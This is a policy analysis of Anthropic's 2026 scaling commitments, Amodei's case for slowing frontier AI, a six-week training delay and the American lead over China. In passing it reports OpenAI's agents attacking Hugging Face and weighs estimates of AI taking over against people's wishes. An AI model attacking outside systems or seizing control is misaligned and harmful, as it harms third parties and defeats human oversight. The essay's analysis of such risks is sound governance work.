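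Anthropic explains its reasons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026). It argues that the total danger depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic has thus made the worse-hands argument part of its policy. It says this situation "has not yet arisen" but seems likely enough to prepare for, so it gave up an existing promise in anticipation of the problem.

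The new policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | At the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | To delay until it can strongly argue that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead | Not met, because other American companies are at most a few months behind |
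| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can strongly argue that it has contained the risk | To match or exceed these competitors' protections, delaying if necessary | Not met, because reviewers found every company's plans for controlling much stronger AI inadequate |
| A competitor has adopted a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay | Possibly met for some safeguards, but requires no slowdown |

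A single careless competitor close behind releases Anthropic from the first two commitments. That is consistent with the worse-hands argument, under which a developer must slow down if its rivals are far behind or no worse than itself. But it also means the policy requires no delay now, when several companies are close together and none of them is safe enough.

The first commitment can also end before the danger does. The promised delay lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic held back a model that it could not show to be safe, it would be free to proceed once a rival came close, even if it had learned nothing new about the model's safety. The policy does not define a significant lead, and Anthropic acknowledges that it will often have to rely on its best judgement.

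"Highly capable" is defined fairly exactly and covers two cases. In one, Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. In the other, AI capabilities improve at twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI, probably because AI is doing the research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which developers use three times as much compute three times as efficiently, a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would produce two years' gains in one year, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

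Anthropic may be getting close to this threshold. After examining the company's internal data and interviewing its staff, METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought that much of the increase came from AI's own help (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The policy instead measures progress in general capabilities against a baseline without much AI help. AI was probably already helping a year earlier, so progress may have more than doubled relative to that baseline, but gains on well-specified tasks may also exaggerate general gains. Even if Anthropic has reached the threshold, its American rivals are close enough to release it from the first commitment.

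The policy also sets out what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do once AI can automate research. Each company should be able to argue strongly that not even a leading state could cause a catastrophe by stealing its weights. That would probably require level four on the five-level security scale, and observers generally place AI companies at two or three. Anthropic considers these industry-wide measures necessary for safety but does not commit to all of them on its own. Its own plan promises ambitious research projects on security, full records of its AI development, systematic checks of how its models behave, and published reports that outsiders review.

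Anthropic remains free to pause in any other circumstances, and writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. But investors, customers or fear of a rival can lead a company not to use that freedom, and Anthropic's old promise was meant to protect it from those pressures.

### Amodei's change of mind

In January 2026, Amodei wrote that the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI was "fundamentally untenable". By September he had decided that companies must slow down, for two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because models were helping to build their successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He proposed that companies take enough time to make each model safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they had, but he did not propose a halt in training.

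In 2023 he thought a slowdown was pointless because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. He wrote that studying the dangers of that period's models would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". He now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" for learning how to build AI well and what goes wrong when companies build it badly.

This reasoning fits the comparison of harms described earlier, in which delay is worthwhile only if people can use the time to make AI safer. But it weakens one of Anthropic's reasons for building stronger models. Since 2023 the company has argued that safety researchers need access to models near the frontier. If researchers still have so much to learn from today's models, they could study them for a long time before they needed the next one.

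Amodei's rule is that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over authoritarian states. The rule limits a slowdown but does not require one, so a company with a two-year lead could follow it without slowing down at all.

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that he opposes a pause because he believes AI can be built safely, but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Unlike the company's scaling policy, this promise does not depend on what competitors do. It conflicts with the reasoning behind that policy, since a company that stopped alone would let developers with weaker protections set the pace. Perhaps Amodei thinks a company should refuse to build something it knows to be catastrophic, whatever others do. That is Bernard Williams's view of George the chemist, and it would be a large departure from the worse-hands argument.

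The promise depends entirely on what Anthropic's leaders believe. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely or how the company would find out if it could not. The promise would be much stronger if Anthropic named a test result, an incident or a finding by outside evaluators that would change its mind. The attack on Hugging Face persuaded Amodei to slow down but not to stop.

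### The six-week delay

Anthropic announced its first steps on 30 November. It postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by then. It also barred itself from using any new frontier model to improve future models for 14 days. Amodei said no incident caused the delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the delay allowed the company to move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. Anthropic had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused general release of new ones.

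According to WPXI, Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and their lead over China seldom exceeds six to 12 months. If every leading American company delayed by six weeks, they would use up between an eighth and a quarter of a lead that size over China. The delay could also use up half of a three-month lead over another American company.

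Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened. Only the company saw the original date, and only it will decide when its safety work is finished. In its October stock market listing documents, it had already told investors that it had put off training a new model for more than a month. Meanwhile, it launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The shares rose almost 16 per cent on the day of Amodei's essay.

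Some of this criticism is unfair. As the commentary acknowledges, a false statement in a listing document carries legal risk, so Anthropic probably did postpone something. Index funds also had to buy the shares that day, which makes the rise hard to interpret. And the models released in autumn were trained earlier, so selling them does not contradict a later delay. The criticism about checking is much stronger, because the 14-day rule exempts work on safety and security, and Anthropic decides where that work ends and work on capabilities begins. Engineers who teach a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, may be doing both.

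Outside evaluators could check the delay and police that boundary, but Dave Karpf, a political communication scholar, doubts that they can be independent. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that supervisors work inside banks because the government requires it and can fine banks that resist. Evaluators who share an office with Anthropic's staff but earn far less may apply for jobs there. He also quotes a critic who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR's report that Anthropic had doubled its speed suggests that the evaluators are willing to publish unwelcome findings, but it does not show that they could stop the company.

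Amodei's best evidence that Anthropic will give up some of its lead for caution is older. In an exchange reproduced by thezvi, he wrote that the company first had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had better protection against hacking. Anthropic probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. The delay was longer than the one in November and gave defenders time to repair their software. But Anthropic delayed the sale of a finished model, so its researchers could keep building in the meantime.

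Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, had listed actions that seemed to contradict Anthropic's call for restraint, including agreements for $500 billion worth of compute and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated the call. The compute agreements fit easily with a slowdown, since a company can use the chips to serve customers or study safety. The spending on faster AI research is much harder to reconcile with one, because Amodei now wants to slow that activity.

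### What the extra time would buy

Amodei expects an extra year or two of safety work to reduce the danger greatly. He gives no figure for the risk with or without the delay, though he believes the right choices can make it "very small".

Greenblatt puts the overall chance that AI takes over against people's wishes at around 40 per cent. If Anthropic were three months ahead of everyone else, which he considers an optimistic case for the company, he would still put it at perhaps 20 per cent. With a lead of two or three years, spent well on safety, he expects it would be substantially lower. These are one expert's judgements and do not come from a model or a count of past cases. The 20 per cent figure matters here because it estimates the danger in supposedly good hands, where the developer that wins the race is more careful than most.

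His estimate can replace the invented figures in the earlier comparison of racing and slowing. If 100 stands for the harm of a certain AI takeover, winning at full speed carries an expected harm of 20. If a slowdown halved this to 10 but raised the rival's chance of winning from 10 to 20 per cent, slowing would be better unless the rival's victory had an expected harm of 100 or more. A supporter of racing would then have to think a Chinese victory at least as bad as a certain AI takeover. Halving is only an assumption, since Greenblatt does not say how much lower the risk would be. If a slowdown reduced the harm only from 20 to 18, the rival's victory would need an expected harm of just 36, which is much easier to defend.

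Amodei and Greenblatt disagree about when time is most valuable. Amodei thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models. Greenblatt thinks researchers may learn little from them about systems far more capable than people, on which he expects today's methods to fail. He hopes that AI will improve safety research, which would make time most valuable shortly before the dangerous systems arrive. But slowing down will also be harder then. If AI is doing the research, progress may be so fast that cutting research compute to a fifth or a tenth delays those systems only briefly.

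A company that uses its lead now may therefore have none left when it needs it most, but if it waits, a rival may steal its model in the meantime. Amodei's measures are a compromise between using the lead now and saving it. He wants an extra year or two, and Anthropic would need almost nine six-week delays to gain one year. The 14-day waits will add even less, because researchers can keep using older models.

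Amodei would like an extra year or two, but he says that democracies can slow by no more than their lead, which he puts at six to 12 months at most times. Even if American companies used the whole lead, they would barely reach the lower end of what he wants. Chinese dependence on American models might extend the time somewhat, since by the earlier estimate a seven-month lead allows a slowdown of four to eight months. To gain a year or two, the United States would need either China's agreement to slow down too or a much larger lead.

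### How large a lead would be enough

In its *2028* paper, Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which matches the extra time Amodei wants. The two figures suggest a threshold that Anthropic has never stated. Once democracies were 12 months ahead, they could use that lead for an extra year of safety work. But that would use up the whole lead, and neither the paper nor the essays commit the company or the country to slowing down at that point.

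Qian complains that nobody will say how large a lead would be enough. She infers from Washington's policies that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". Amodei wrote that democracies should keep their lead "as large as possible" to have room for pacing. Qian points out that one way to enlarge the lead is to push American AI forward, including by having AI improve itself. That would speed up the process that Amodei wants to slow. She fears that "get ahead first" will become a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI. Without a stated threshold, no lead, however large, would oblige anyone to stop.

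Developers have a reasonable defence for not committing to slow down at a fixed lead. Estimates of the Chinese lag differ by several months, both sides have unreleased models, and a theft could remove the lead overnight. A company that promised to slow down once its lead reached 12 months might act on a wrong estimate, or a rival might hide its progress to make an American company slow down. In its scaling policy, Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell which of its three situations applies. A fixed number could also go out of date, because a month of lead may matter much more once AI does most of the research.

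But a developer that is uncertain about its rival can still state a threshold if it leaves a margin. Most estimates since 2025 have put Chinese models four to eight months behind. A cautious rule could start from the shortest lag, subtract a margin of three months and allow the leaders to give up one month of progress. With a typical lag of seven months, the same rule would allow four. Planning for the shortest lag instead of the typical one therefore cuts the permitted slowdown by three quarters, but does not eliminate it. The rule could also require the slowdown to end if a new Chinese model shortened the lag, so a mistaken estimate would do harm only until it was corrected.

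Anthropic also already sets numerical thresholds for things that are just as hard to measure. Its definition of a highly capable model requires a factor of five in cost or a doubling in the rate of progress. The company adjusted the definition in April and again in July, and admitted that the definition had "proven difficult to operationalize". It could likewise publish a number for a significant lead and then correct it.

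A condition for stopping can be clear even when the evidence on whether it has been met is unclear. Before Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, he was long unsure about the German bomb, but he knew what evidence would make him leave. A developer today may be equally unsure how far behind its rival is, but it could still say what it would do if it found out.

### Who would have to slow down

These conditions refer to different leads. In its scaling policy, Anthropic compares itself with every competitor, including OpenAI and Google, while Amodei's limit concerns American companies' collective lead over China. A company can be seven months ahead of China but only seven weeks ahead of its nearest rival, so it matters which lead a condition refers to.

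If Anthropic stopped improving its models for six months while OpenAI, Google and everyone else carried on, the American lead over China would shrink by no more than the gap between Anthropic and the next American company, which is a few months at most. Fear of China therefore gives one company very little reason to refuse to slow down alone. China would have a serious chance of winning only if all the leading American companies slowed together.

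Anthropic would have to rely on a different fear, that American competitors would be less careful with the lead it gave up. That fear has some basis if the lead went to xAI, but little if it went mainly to OpenAI and Google, whose safety grades are close to Anthropic's. A company that slowed down alone would also find it harder to influence the others. According to Calvin, Anthropic commented after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". If that were true, no company could justify slowing down first. Amodei has agreed that Anthropic could have handled the comment better, and he concedes in his November essay that good practice can spread from a company that is not in the lead.

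One company slowing down alone would still do some good. The 2026 incidents came from particular companies' models, and those companies might have prevented them by spending more time securing their own tests. But slowing down alone would not stop others from reaching the same dangerous capabilities a few months later. A company can therefore have a duty to the public to take extra care with its own models, whatever its rivals do, without having a duty to stop developing frontier models permanently.

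The leading American companies could together slow down by several months without letting China overtake them, so the China argument requires more of them collectively than individually. So far they have made only separate promises. In June, Anthropic proposed a worldwide arrangement to slow or pause AI, loosely modelled on the treaties that limited intermediate-range nuclear missiles. It thought a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could credibly show that they had slowed. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes Bentley University mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who doubted that this was "a genuine call to slow down". A pledge that applies only if every rival makes it too may well never take effect. Anthropic has since delayed a model without waiting for others, which is some evidence against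 his view.

A company can avoid ever slowing down by arguing that it cannot slow alone because of its American rivals, and that Washington must not slow all American companies because of China. But the first argument is a reason to support a law that binds those rivals too, and the second counts against that law only if it would use up the American lead over China. If that lead is six to 12 months, Amodei's figure, a modest law would not use it up.

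That leaves the government with the largest share of the duty. It can slow every American company at once, spare them the antitrust risk of a private agreement, and negotiate with Beijing. Karpf argues that companies will write rules for themselves that suit their own interests, and that Amodei's proposals all favour Anthropic. Amodei now agrees at least that nobody should trust self-regulation as a complete solution. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States could regulate without first reaching an agreement with China, because Chinese companies would also lose some of the American progress they rely on. It predicts that American companies would lose revenue in a slowdown, but not necessarily to their Chinese competitors.
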